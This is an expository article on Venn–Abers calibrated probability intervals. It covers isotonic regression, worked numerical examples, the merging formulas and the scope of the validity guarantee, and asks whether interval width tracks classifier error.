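# Calibrated probability intervals and whether their width tracks classifier error

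## Scores, calibrated probabilities and interval predictions

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, labelled by convention 1 (positive) and 0 (negative). Many classifiers also output a probability that the label is 1. Some output a lower and an upper probability, such as 0.62 and 0.71. The best-known method for producing such pairs is the Venn–Abers predictor, from Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej. It gets the lower probability by assuming the new case is negative and the upper one by assuming it is positive. The interval width is the difference between the two.

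People who work with these intervals often read a wide one as a warning. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) takes it to signify high uncertainty in the probability. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) takes it to signify uncertainty about the true label, but concedes that the method's formal guarantees do not strictly hold in its application. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), on clinical decision support, takes it to signify high ambiguity about whether a patient truly needs a change of treatment, "regardless of the predicted class probability". Uncertainty about a probability is different from uncertainty about a label, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

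### Scores, thresholds and labels

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to screen patients for a disease. The classifier takes a patient's blood measurements and outputs a score, such as 0.83, with a higher score indicating a stronger case for "positive". Logistic regression and most neural networks output scores between 0 and 1, but a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between the classes) can output any real number.

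The hospital needs a label to act on a score, so it picks a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the patient at 0.83 gets the label 1 and a patient at 0.31 gets the label 0. If missing a sick patient is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up, the hospital might lower the threshold to 0.2, and the patient at 0.31 would also get the label 1. A classifier error is a wrong label, so the error rate depends on both the threshold and the scores.

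Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a score of 0.83 cannot be read as an 83% chance of disease without strong assumptions about the data. Even if the classifier ranks patients well, the disease may well be present in only 60% of those who score around 0.83.

### Calibration

Write Y for the true label and P for the probability the classifier gives. The classifier is calibrated if

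E(Y | P) = P.

Since Y is either 0 or 1, its expected value in a group is the share of positives in that group. So the condition requires that 70% of the patients given 0.7 are sick, 10% of those given 0.1, and so on for every value the classifier uses.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still make many errors. If half of 1,000 patients are sick, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because half of the patients given that score are sick. It is also useless, since whichever label the hospital attaches to 0.5 will be wrong for 500 patients. A second classifier gives 0.9 to 500 of these patients, of whom 450 are sick, and 0.1 to the other 500, of whom 50 are sick. It is also perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 it makes only 100 errors.

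For a calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the error rate among patients given probability p is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Patients at 0.9 get a wrong label 10% of the time, patients at 0.6 get one 40% of the time, and patients at 0.5 get one half the time. Because a calibrated probability already gives the expected error rate, interval width is worth reporting as a warning of errors only if it adds information beyond that probability.

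Calibration is also a property of groups, so a calibrated probability can differ widely from an individual patient's risk. Gupta and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated exactly when its output equals the average label within groups defined by some function of the inputs. P is the true probability for a patient with those measurements if the groups are as fine as the inputs themselves, and the base rate if there is only one group. Between these extremes, a calibrated classifier may give 0.3 to a group in which half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 55% risk.

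### From scores to probabilities

The usual way to fix a miscalibrated score is to keep the classifier unchanged and add a curve that converts its scores into probabilities. The hospital fits this curve on a calibration set of labelled patients who were not used in training.

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for support vector machines, uses an S-shaped curve to turn a score s into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)). The method picks the A and B that make the labels in the calibration set most likely. With A = −2 and B = 1.25, for instance, a score of 0.83 becomes 0.60 and a score of 0.31 becomes 0.35. Estimating A and B takes little data. But if the real relation between score and disease has another shape, no choice of A and B will fit it. Gupta and colleagues show that parametric methods like this one cannot guarantee calibration for every possible data distribution,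 however large the calibration set.

Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all curves that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared distance to the labels. For example, suppose six calibration patients, in order of score, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The labels decrease only once, between the third patient and the fourth. Isotonic regression pools those two and gives both their average, so the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is always a staircase, where each step covers a block of neighbouring patients and its height is the share of positives in that block. The top step here is a probability of exactly 1, based on two patients.

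The reliability of any such curve depends on how closely the new patients resemble the calibration patients. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent sampling from one fixed population, because it also holds for draws without replacement from a finite list, which are not independent. If the hospital picks its calibration set at random from this year's patients and applies the curve to others on the same list, exchangeability holds. If it has since bought a new blood analyser or begun taking referrals from another region, exchangeability probably fails, and the hospital faces distribution shift.

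### Class overlap and lack of data

Two patients each have an estimated probability of 0.5 of being sick. One has an antibody level of 40, and the hospital has records of 10,000 earlier patients at about that level, 5,000 of them sick. The other has a level of 95, and the hospital has two such records, one sick and one healthy.

The uncertainty about the patient at 40 comes from class overlap. Sick and healthy people can have the same reading, so another 10,000 records would not change the estimate. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty about the patient at 95 is mostly epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, and 200 more records might move the estimate to 0.9 or to 0.1. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts tossing a coin with being asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who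 knows no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word and not about the coin.

A single probability cannot express this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that is certainly fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Averaging over the unknown coin's possible biases gives a probability of 1/2 for heads, the same as for the fair coin. Distinguishing the two requires a second number, which is a large part of the appeal of intervals.

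The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests, because it depends on the classifier's inputs. Suppose a second blood marker separates the sick from the healthy among patients with a level of 40. Adding it to the inputs removes the overlap, so the fifty-fifty uncertainty at that level is irreducible only if the hospital measures nothing else. But the classifier then has more to learn from the same 10,000 records, so the uncertainty from lack of data grows. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the related point that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

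*CASCADE Conformal Prediction* introduces interval width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, then interprets a wide interval as ambiguity about what the patient needs. This interpretation seems questionable, because the needs of the patient at level 40 are as ambiguous as they can be even though no data are missing.

### What an interval is an interval of

An interval-valued prediction gives a range of probabilities for the label 1 instead of the single number an ordinary classifier gives. The guarantee attached to that range depends on the method. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) describes the main idea behind Venn–Abers as an interval that is certain to contain a calibrated prediction. Calibration is a weak requirement, so such an interval may not contain a patient's true risk.

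Suppose 100 calibration patients all have the same score, and 30 of them are sick. A new patient also has that score. Counting the new patient as healthy gives 30 sick out of 101, or 0.297, while counting them as sick gives 31 out of 101, or 0.307. The Venn–Abers interval is therefore about 0.01 wide.

A **confidence interval** for the probability is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true rate in at least, say, 95% of repetitions. For 30 sick out of 100, the standard approximation gives roughly 0.21 to 0.39, which is about 18 times as wide as the Venn–Abers interval of 0.297 to 0.307. This ratio grows with more data, since the width of the confidence interval shrinks like 1/√n and the Venn–Abers width in this single-group case shrinks like 1/n. Gupta and colleagues use a similar setup to argue that a guarantee on the distance between prediction and true rate would need a larger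 interval than the Venn–Abers one. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the Venn–Abers interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability, but that description fits a confidence interval, and the Venn–Abers method does not provide such a guarantee. If the true rate in the example is 0.35, which is consistent with the data, the Venn–Abers interval misses it.

The rate in the example is the rate among everyone with the same score. A confidence interval for the risk of a patient with particular measurements is even harder to obtain. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average width of such intervals when the measurements vary continuously and the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. If the label is a fair coin flip, 90% intervals must have an average width of at least 0.45, however much data there is. Narrow intervals for individual risk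 therefore require some assumption about the shape of the risk curve.

A **Bayesian credible interval** starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible rate was before seeing the data. The data update the prior to a posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, 30 sick out of 100 gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.40. For the patient at level 95, with one sick and one healthy predecessor, the same prior gives about 0.09 to 0.91. The interval is wider with less data, as people hope it will be, but someone has to justify the prior.

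A **conformal prediction set** is a set of labels, not a range of probabilities, and is built to contain the true label with a chosen frequency such as 90%. With two labels, the possible sets are {0}, {1}, {0, 1} and occasionally the empty set. These sets are often much less informative with two labels than with many, according to MAPIE's *Theoretical Description*, the documentation of a software library for such methods. In the group where 30% are sick, the set {0} would be right for only 70% of patients, so a method that must be right for 90% has to return {0, 1} for at least two thirds of them, however much data it has. Class overlap enlarges the sets without widening a confidence interval for the probability. In the extreme case, given by Gupta and colleagues, every patient's true probability is 0.5. A confidence interval could then have zero width, because there is nothing left to learn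 about the probability, but a 90% prediction set would still have to be {0, 1} for at least 80% of patients.

### When the interval is wide

In the hospital example, suppose one patient has the interval 0.49 to 0.51 and another has the interval 0.70 to 0.95. The second interval is more than ten times as wide, but both its ends lie on the same side of the threshold, while the first patient's label is close to a coin flip. Users commonly merge the two ends of an interval into one probability with the formula p1 / (1 − p0 + p1), where p0 is the lower number and p1 the upper. This gives 0.50 for the first patient and 0.76 for the second. If these merged probabilities are calibrated, which no theorem guarantees, the label is wrong half the time for patients with the narrow interval and about a quarter of the time for patients with the wide one.

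Two patients don't show what happens on average, and wide intervals could still go with wrong labels in most real data. A hospital that refers patients with wide intervals to a doctor is relying on this. One question is therefore whether the error rate is higher where the interval is wide.

Even if wider intervals go with more errors, the width may add nothing to the probability. If wide intervals are common around 0.5 and rare near 0 and 1, width would correlate with error only because it correlates with the probability, and the hospital could do just as well by sending the doctor everyone near 0.5. A more informative test compares patients with the same probability. Suppose all the patients whose merged probability is 0.8, where calibration predicts errors in 20% of cases, are split into two halves by width. If the wide half has an error rate of 30% and the narrow half 10%, the width carries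 information that the probability lacks. If both halves have an error rate of 20%, it carries none, at least about errors. If the ambiguity described in *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* is supposed to show up in wrong labels, the paper's phrase "regardless of the predicted class probability" implies that the two halves have different error rates.

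## How the lower and upper probabilities are computed

The Venn–Abers predictor belongs to the family of Venn predictors, which Vovk and others introduced in 2003. To estimate a probability, a Venn predictor puts the new case in a category with similar labelled cases and calculates the share of positives in that category twice, counting the new case first as a 0 and then as a 1.

### Venn predictors

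A Venn predictor needs a rule for sorting cases into categories. Vovk and Petej (2012), in the working paper *Venn–Abers Predictors*, explain that two cases belong together if they are similar enough for the label of one to help predict the label of the other. A hospital might sort its patients by age band, or by which tenth of the score range their scores fall in. The rule may also use the labels, including the one assumed for the new case. The only formal requirement is that the order of the cases does not affect how they are grouped.

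With such a rule, the procedure is:

1. Add the new case to the labelled cases with the label 0, and sort all of them into categories.
2. Take the share of positives in the new case's category. This is p0.
3. Repeat both steps with the label 1 to get p1.

If the rule ignores labels, as age bands do, the new case lands in the same category both times. Suppose that category holds n calibration cases, k of them positive. Then

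p0 = k / (n + 1) and p1 = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

The 100 patients with equal scores in the previous section, 30 of them sick, are an example of this. The width is 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases, and does not depend on k, the number that are positive. With nine calibration cases, the interval is 0 to 0.1 if none is positive and 0.5 to 0.6 if five are.

The hard part is choosing good categories. If everyone is in a single category, all patients get the same very narrow interval around the base rate, which doesn't help tell them apart. If each case has its own category, the shares are 0/1 and 1/1, so everyone gets the interval from 0 to 1. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, use these two extremes to show that a calibration guarantee alone does not make a prediction useful.

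Venn–Abers predictors let isotonic regression choose the categories. "Abers" stands for Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, whose 1955 paper introduced the underlying technique.

### The Venn–Abers algorithm

Suppose for now that every case already has a score. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Place the new case among the calibration cases in order of score, and give it the label 0.
2. Make each distinct score a block of its own. The value of a block is the share of positives in it, which at this stage is 0 or 1 unless several cases have the same score.
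3. Look for two neighbouring blocks where the left one has the higher value, and pool them. If the left block has a₁ positives among N₁ cases and the right one a₂ among N₂, the new block has the value (a₁ + a₂) / (N₁ + N₂).
4. Repeat step 3 until the values never decrease from left to right.
5. Read off the value of the block that contains the new case. This is p0.
6. Change the new case's label to 1 and start again from step 2. The value at the new case is now p1.

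Steps 2 to 4 are the pair-adjacent violators algorithm (PAVA), where the "violators" are neighbouring blocks in the wrong order. Each pooling reduces the number of blocks by one, so the procedure always stops. The conference version of *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2014) defines the resulting curve as the non-decreasing one that makes the observed labels most likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues define it by least squares, but for labels of 0 and 1 both definitions give the same step function.

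Venn–Abers predictors are Venn predictors because each block's value is the share of positives in it. Two cases are in the same category if the curve gives them the same value. Unlike age bands, these categories can change when the new case's label changes. When they do, the width is no longer simply 1 / (n + 1).

### A worked example with ten calibration cases

Ten calibration cases have the scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Their labels, in that order, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

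In isotonic regression on these ten cases alone, the positive at 0.3 is followed by a negative at 0.4, so the two pool to 1/2. This is higher than the 0 at 0.5, so that case joins them and the value falls to 1/3. The positive at 0.6 and the negative at 0.7 pool to 1/2. The remaining cases are already in order, so the staircase has the values 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

Now a new case arrives with a score of 0.65. With the label 0, it sits between a positive at 0.6 and a negative at 0.7. The case at 0.6 pools with the new one to give 1/2, and then with the case at 0.7 to give 1/3. The block to their left, from 0.3 to 0.5, also has the value 1/3. Equal values are not a violation, so the pooling stops at p0 = 1/3. (Strictly, blocks with equal values form one category, but two positives out of six is also 1/3.)

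With the label 1, the new case pools with the negative at 0.7 to give an average of 1/2. The positive at 0.6 has a label value of 1, which is higher than 1/2, so it joins them and the block has two positives out of three. This gives p1 = 2/3 and a width of 0.33. The merged probability is (2/3) / (1 − 1/3 + 2/3) = 0.50.

A second new case has a score of 0.15. With the label 0, it joins the negatives at 0.1 and 0.2, so p0 = 0. With the label 1, its label is higher than that of the negative at 0.2, so the two pool to 1/2. The cases from 0.3 to 0.5 pool to 1/3 as before. Because 1/3 is lower than 1/2, the two blocks also pool, which gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 3) = 2/5. The next block, at 0.6 and 0.7, has a higher value of 1/2, so pooling stops before it and p1 = 2/5. The width is 0.40 and the merged probability is 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.29.

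| Cases in the fit | Blocks, with the share of positives in each | Value at the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration cases only | {0.1, 0.2}: 0/2; {0.3, 0.4, 0.5}: 1/3; {0.6, 0.7}: 1/2; {0.8, 0.9, 1.0}: 3/3 | – |
| New case at 0.65, label 0 | {0.1, 0.2}: 0/2; {0.3, 0.4, 0.5}: 1/3; {0.6, 0.65, 0.7}: 1/3; {0.8, 0.9, 1.0}: 3/3 | p0 = 1/3 |
| New case at 0.65, label 1 | {0.1, 0.2}: 0/2; {0.3, 0.4, 0.5}: 1/3; {0.6, 0.65, 0.7}: 2/3; {0.8, 0.9, 1.0}: 3/3 | p1 = 2/3 |
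| New case at 0.15, label 0 | {0.1, 0.15, 0.2}: 0/3; {0.3, 0.4, 0.5}: 1/3; {0.6, 0.7}: 1/2; {0.8, 0.9, 1.0}: 3/3 | p0 = 0 |
| New case at 0.15, label 1 | {0.1}: 0/1; {0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5}: 2/5; {0.6, 0.7}: 1/2; {0.8, 0.9, 1.0}: 3/3 | p1 = 2/5 |

At 0.65, the new case shares a block with the same two neighbours under both labels, so its lower and upper probabilities are those given by the formula for a fixed category with n = 2 and k = 1. At 0.15, it shares a block with the cases at 0.1 and 0.2 under one label, and with all the cases from 0.2 to 0.5 under the other.

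Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so a new case at 0.61 gets the same pair as one at 0.69. The ten calibration cases leave eleven gaps where a new score can fall, and the algorithm gives one pair for each:

| New score | p0 | p1 | Width | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
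| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| above 1.0 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Both p0 and p1 stay level or rise as the score rises, but they rise at different scores, so the interval's width goes up and down. The interval is widest where the merged probability is 0.60, not 0.50, in the gap where the original step function jumps from 1/2 to 1.

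### Where the scores come from

In practice, a trained model produces the scores that were given in the example. The versions of the method differ mainly in which cases are used to train that model.

The original version has no separate calibration set. The hospital adds the new patient to its training data with the label 0, trains the model on all of it, scores everyone, and runs isotonic regression on those scores. Then it repeats the whole process with the label 1. p0 is typically smaller than p1 but need not be, because the model is usually different the second time, so the scores can change along with the labels.

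Retraining also affects what the width means. Vovk and Petej describe the algorithm as a check on how robust the prediction is to changes in both the model and the calibration curve. If a very flexible model bases its score on only a few similar patients, one extra label can change the score a lot, and p0 and p1 can be far apart even with a huge data set.

The drawback is computing time. Petej (2018) notes in *Inductive Venn–Abers prediction for regression* that the hospital has to retrain the model twice for each new case. If training takes one minute, 1,000 new patients require 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. In their experiments, Vovk and Petej averaged this version over 16 random splits of each data set and the faster methods over 100.

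One shortcut is to train the model once, without the new patient, and still run isotonic regression on the training cases. Vovk and Petej call this the simplified version and show that its intervals can be badly miscalibrated. In their counterexample, half of all cases are positive, and the model has memorised its training inputs. It scores those inputs 0 or 1 and any unseen input 2. Every new case therefore ranks above all the old ones and gets an interval from about 2/3 to 1, although only half of the new cases are positive. The example is deliberately artificial. On nine real data sets, the simplified version had the lowest log loss on four and the original on another four, so the shortcut did no obvious harm there.

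*Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) introduced the **inductive version**, which avoids the problem by using a separate calibration set. The trained model scores the calibration patients and the new patient, and the two isotonic regressions run on those scores. The ten-case example is an inductive Venn–Abers predictor. Because the scores are the same in both fits, p0 is always strictly smaller than p1.

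An inductive interval comes from a model trained without the new patient, so its width reflects only how sensitive the calibration step is to one more label. The width in the original version also reflects how much the model itself would change. Two hospitals could therefore both report "Venn–Abers interval widths" and mean different things.

The inductive version is also very fast. It needs one round of training, and it can prepare a table like the one above in advance instead of running isotonic regression for each new patient. Vovk and colleagues build the table using a geometric picture of isotonic regression. They take the calibration cases in order of score and plot the number of positives so far against the number of cases so far. If a string is stretched tightly underneath the points, its slopes are the values of the isotonic curve. In the ten-case example, the string runs from (0,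 0) to (10, 5) and bends at (2, 0), (5, 1) and (7, 2), so its slopes are 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

To compute p1 for every possible new score, the algorithm adds a positive case at the far left and moves it right one position at a time, repairing the string after each move. A similar pass with a negative case gives p0. The total work for all positions is proportional to k, the number of calibration cases. Sorting the scores beforehand takes longer, with time proportional to k log k. After that, each new case needs only a binary search, which takes time proportional to log k, or about 14 comparisons with 10,000 calibration cases.

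In the inductive version, the model cannot learn from the calibration cases, and the calibration curve cannot use the training cases. The **cross version**, from the same paper, uses all the data for both purposes. The hospital splits its labelled patients into K parts, or folds. Each fold serves once as the calibration set for a model trained on the other folds, so a new patient gets K pairs. With ten folds and one minute per round, training takes ten minutes in total, however many new patients arrive. Each new patient then needs ten quick searches.

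The cross version combines the K pairs with geometric means. The geometric mean of K numbers is the K-th root of their product. Writing GM for it, the combined probability is

p = GM(p1) / (GM(1 − p0) + GM(p1)).

Vovk and colleagues prove the calibration guarantee only for the inductive version and rely on experiments for the cross version. In those experiments, the cross version consistently gave more accurate probabilities than Platt scaling and ordinary isotonic regression.

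The cross version outputs a single probability. To get an interval, one can still use 1 − GM(1 − p0) as the lower end and GM(p1) as the upper end, and Vovk and colleagues point out that this interval is narrower than the one from ordinary averages. Its width is a doubtful warning signal when the folds disagree. Suppose two folds give a patient the intervals 0.20 to 0.22 and 0.70 to 0.72. The combined lower end is then 0.51 and the upper end is 0.40, so the ends are in the wrong order. It seems that a warning should catch a patient whose risk is 20% according to one model and 70% according to another, but the combined width does not.

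Recent work goes beyond two classes. Van der Laan and Alaa present a version for arbitrary prediction tasks, which would cover several classes, although their experiments all predict numerical outcomes and their isotonic step still orders cases by a single score. Petej and Vovk (2026) address regression, where the label can be any real number, in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*. They trim the extreme labels in the calibration set and give the new case the highest and lowest remaining values instead of 1 and 0.

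### Merging the pair into one probability

Many uses, such as comparing a patient's risk with a threshold, require a single probability. The formula p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1) gives the value that is least bad in the worst case.

Vovk and Petej measure badness by log loss, which is −ln p if the label turns out to be 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it turns out to be 0. A confident wrong prediction therefore costs a lot, and a wrong prediction of exactly 0 or 1 costs infinitely much. If the label is 1, the predictor would have done the right calculation by using p1, so the extra loss from using p is

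−ln p + ln p1 = ln(p1 / p).

If the label is 0, the right number was p0, and the extra loss is

−ln(1 − p) + ln(1 − p0) = ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p)).

Raising p makes the first smaller and the second larger. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

p1 / p = (1 − p0) / (1 − p).

Multiplying out gives p1 − p1·p = p − p0·p, and so

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1).

p1 can also be read as a weight for the label 1, and 1 − p0 as a weight for the label 0. These weights add up to more than 1, so the formula rescales them to sum to 1. With K pairs, applying the same argument to the total extra loss gives the formula with geometric means.

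The denominator is 1 + w, where w is the width p1 − p0. The extra loss at the best p is therefore ln(1 + w), whichever label the case has. This is ln(4/3), or about 0.29, for the new case at 0.65, and about 0.01 for an interval of width 0.01. In this narrow sense, the width measures how much one can lose by replacing the pair with a single number.

The square loss, (y − p)² for the label y, leads to a different formula. Setting the extra losses equal gives

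p² − p0² = (1 − p)² − (1 − p1)²,

and the p² terms cancel, which leaves

p = p1 + p0²/2 − p1²/2.

For the new case at 0.65 this is again 0.50. For the one at 0.15 it is 0.32, compared with 0.29 under log loss.

Both results are higher than 0.20, the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 0.40. This happens because merging pulls the midpoint towards 0.5. If m is the midpoint (p0 + p1) / 2, the formulas become

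log loss: p − 1/2 = (m − 1/2) / (1 + w)

square loss: p − 1/2 = (m − 1/2)(1 − w).

A narrow interval hardly moves, but a wide one moves a lot, and somewhat more under square loss. For intervals centred on 0.9:

| Interval | Width | Merged, log loss | Merged, square loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.864 | 0.860 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.820 |

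The pull also keeps merged probabilities from ever being exactly 0 or 1. For a calibration set with five negatives and five positives, Vovk and colleagues prove that the merged probability lies between 1/7 and 6/7. Ordinary isotonic regression, by contrast, gives everyone in its bottom block a probability of 0 if no calibration case there is positive. One new positive patient in that block then makes the average log loss infinite. This happened with every combination of classifier and data set that Vovk and Petej tried when they used the training cases for calibration as well.

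At a threshold of 0.5, the pull never changes a label, because the merged probability stays on the same side of 0.5 as the midpoint. The pull can change a label at other thresholds, so the interval's width can affect a decision even if nobody looks at it separately. For example, the hospital that labels patients positive from 0.2 upwards might have a patient with the interval 0.05 to 0.30. The midpoint is 0.175, but the merged probability under log loss is 0.30 / 1.25 = 0.24, so the patient gets the label 1.

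Vovk and Petej merge the lower and upper probabilities into one only to compare methods by their losses. They believe that the size of the interval "carries valuable information about the uncertainty of the prediction", but their experiments measure the losses of the merged probabilities and do not test whether wider intervals go with more errors.

Merging also complicates the test proposed in the previous section, which splits patients with the same merged probability into a wide half and a narrow half. The intervals 0.798 to 0.808 and 0.76 to 0.96 both merge to 0.80 under log loss, but their midpoints are 0.803 and 0.86. If merging pulls the probability towards 0.5 by about the right amount, 20% of the labels will be wrong in both groups. If it pulls too far and the midpoint is the better estimate, only about 14% of the labels will be wrong in the wide group, compared with about 20% in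 the narrow group, and wider intervals will appear to go with fewer errors.

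## What the validity guarantee covers

Vovk and Petej prove a validity guarantee for the pair of probabilities before merging, but people often think it covers more than it does. No theorem guarantees that the merged probabilities are calibrated.

### The theorem and its proof

Vovk and Petej assume that the labelled cases and the new case are independent draws from one distribution. They use the term "selector" for a random variable S that equals 0 or 1, and P_S is the probability it picks: p0 if S = 0 and p1 if S = 1. Their Theorem 1 states that for every Venn predictor there is a selector such that

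E(Y | P_S) = P_S.

So one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, as long as someone picks the right one each time.

The proof uses the true label as the selector, S = Y. It picks p1 for patients who turn out to be sick and p0 for patients who turn out to be healthy. To see why this works, take the patient with a score of 0.65 from the ten-case example, and suppose she is in fact sick. Then p1 comes from a list of eleven patients who all have their correct labels. The shares of positives in the four blocks of that list are 0/2, 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3, and she is in the third block, with the patients at 0.6 and 0.7. The argument then runs as follows:

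1. Forget which of the eleven patients is the new one. Because the cases are exchangeable, each of them was equally likely to be the new one.
2. Isotonic regression on the correctly labelled list gives the same blocks whoever was new, since it ignores the order in which patients arrived.
3. Suppose the selected probability is 2/3. The new patient is then one of the three in that block, with equal chances. Two of the three are sick, so the new patient is sick with probability 2/3.
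4. The same holds for every other value and every other list, so it also holds on average over all lists.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give essentially the same proof for the inductive version and assume only exchangeability.

A hospital can't use this selector, because it would need to know the label it is trying to predict. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the theorem mainly offers theoretical guidance, since it doesn't determine which number to output. Only the mixture, with p1 for the sick and p0 for the healthy, is calibrated. Gupta and colleagues describe p1 as perfectly calibrated when the label is 1 and p0 as perfectly calibrated when it is 0, but neither is strictly true. The label is always 1 among sick patients, so a p1 of 2/3 is not calibrated for them.

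Vovk and Petej show that it is essentially impossible to get the same guarantee from a single probability instead of a pair. Their Theorem 2 covers methods that output a set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the order of the labelled cases. If the set always contains a perfectly calibrated choice in the sense of Theorem 1, and that choice doesn't depend on the order either, then the set contains both outputs of some Venn predictor.

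### Does the interval contain the true probability?

Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, write that "the interval must contain the true probability". They reason that one end of the interval is the well-calibrated estimate if the case is negative and the other is the estimate if it is positive, and the case must be one or the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues write, more carefully, that the interval "contains a prediction that is calibrated".

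The reasoning in Löfström and colleagues is sound up to the last step. One of the two assumed labels is correct, so one of the two isotonic regressions ran on correct data. But that regression gives a calibrated prediction, which can be far from the patient's own risk.

Vovk and Petej provide the clearest counterexample, a Venn predictor that ignores the inputs and puts every case in a single category. With l labelled cases, k of them positive, every new case gets the interval from k / (l + 1) to (k + 1) / (l + 1), and Theorem 1 applies.

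In the earlier group, where half the patients have a 5% risk and half a 55% risk, if 300 of 999 labelled patients are sick, everyone gets the interval from 0.300 to 0.301, which contains nobody's risk. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone also gets the label 0, which is wrong for 5% of the low-risk patients and 55% of the high-risk patients, even though their intervals have the same width.

Suppose a second predictor puts the two risk groups in separate categories, and 25 of 499 labelled low-risk patients are sick. A new low-risk patient gets the interval from 0.050 to 0.052. Both predictors satisfy the theorem, but their intervals for this patient don't overlap, so they can't both contain her true probability.

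Constant predictions can also score well on calibration measures in practice. In the benchmark of 21 models in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, a baseline that ignores the inputs had the best average rank on one calibration index. It ranked near the bottom on log loss, which also depends on how well a model distinguishes between patients.

The strong wording also fails if "true probability" means the rate among all patients in the same category, because the interval is much narrower than the sampling error. With a true rate of 30% and 100 labelled patients in the category, the interval contains 0.30 only if exactly 30 of them are sick, which happens about 9% of the time. With 10,000 labelled patients, it contains the true rate less than 1% of the time.

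Gupta and colleagues tried but failed to prove a weaker claim: that the midpoint of a Venn interval differs from a calibrated value by at most half the interval's width. They conjecture instead that some point in the interval is calibrated to within the width plus a term of order 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases. For a classifier with a large calibration set, most of that margin would come from the 1/√n term, which the reported interval doesn't include.

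### An average over cases and calibration sets

The guarantee averages over both new patients and calibration sets. Van der Laan and Alaa therefore call the calibrated prediction "marginally perfectly calibrated". They distinguish this from conditional calibration, which would hold for the one calibration set a hospital has.

Suppose many hospitals each have 100 labelled patients, a single category and a true disease rate of 30%. At one hospital, 40 of the 100 happen to be sick, so it gives every future patient the interval from 0.396 to 0.406. The theorem still holds. The patients whose selected probability is 40/101 are the healthy patients at hospitals that counted 40 sick and the sick patients at hospitals that counted 39. No single hospital sees this whole group, in which 40/101 of the patients are sick even though the disease rate is 30% everywhere.

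Large calibration sets reduce the problem. Van der Laan and Alaa prove that each of the calibration curves behind a Venn prediction becomes conditionally calibrated as the data grow, provided the number of bins doesn't grow too fast. This supports trusting p0 and p1 when every block has a lot of data, but it is little reason to trust them for the rare patients with wide intervals.

For those patients, Theorem 1 does not promise calibration. Consider a list of three patients, where the one with the lowest score is sick and the other two are healthy. A hospital draws one of the three at random as the new patient and calibrates on the other two. The cases are exchangeable, so the guarantee applies. Venn–Abers gives these results:

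| New patient | True label | p0 | p1 | Width | Probability selected by the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Middle score | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Highest score | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The selected probability is always 1/3, and a third of new patients are sick, exactly as the theorem requires. But the patient with the wide interval is always healthy, even though the interval runs from 1/3 to 1. The rate of disease among wide-interval cases is 0, which is outside the interval. This happens because the theorem groups patients by their selected probability and not by width. (A classifier that ranks its only sick patient last is a bad one, but the theorem covers bad classifiers too.)

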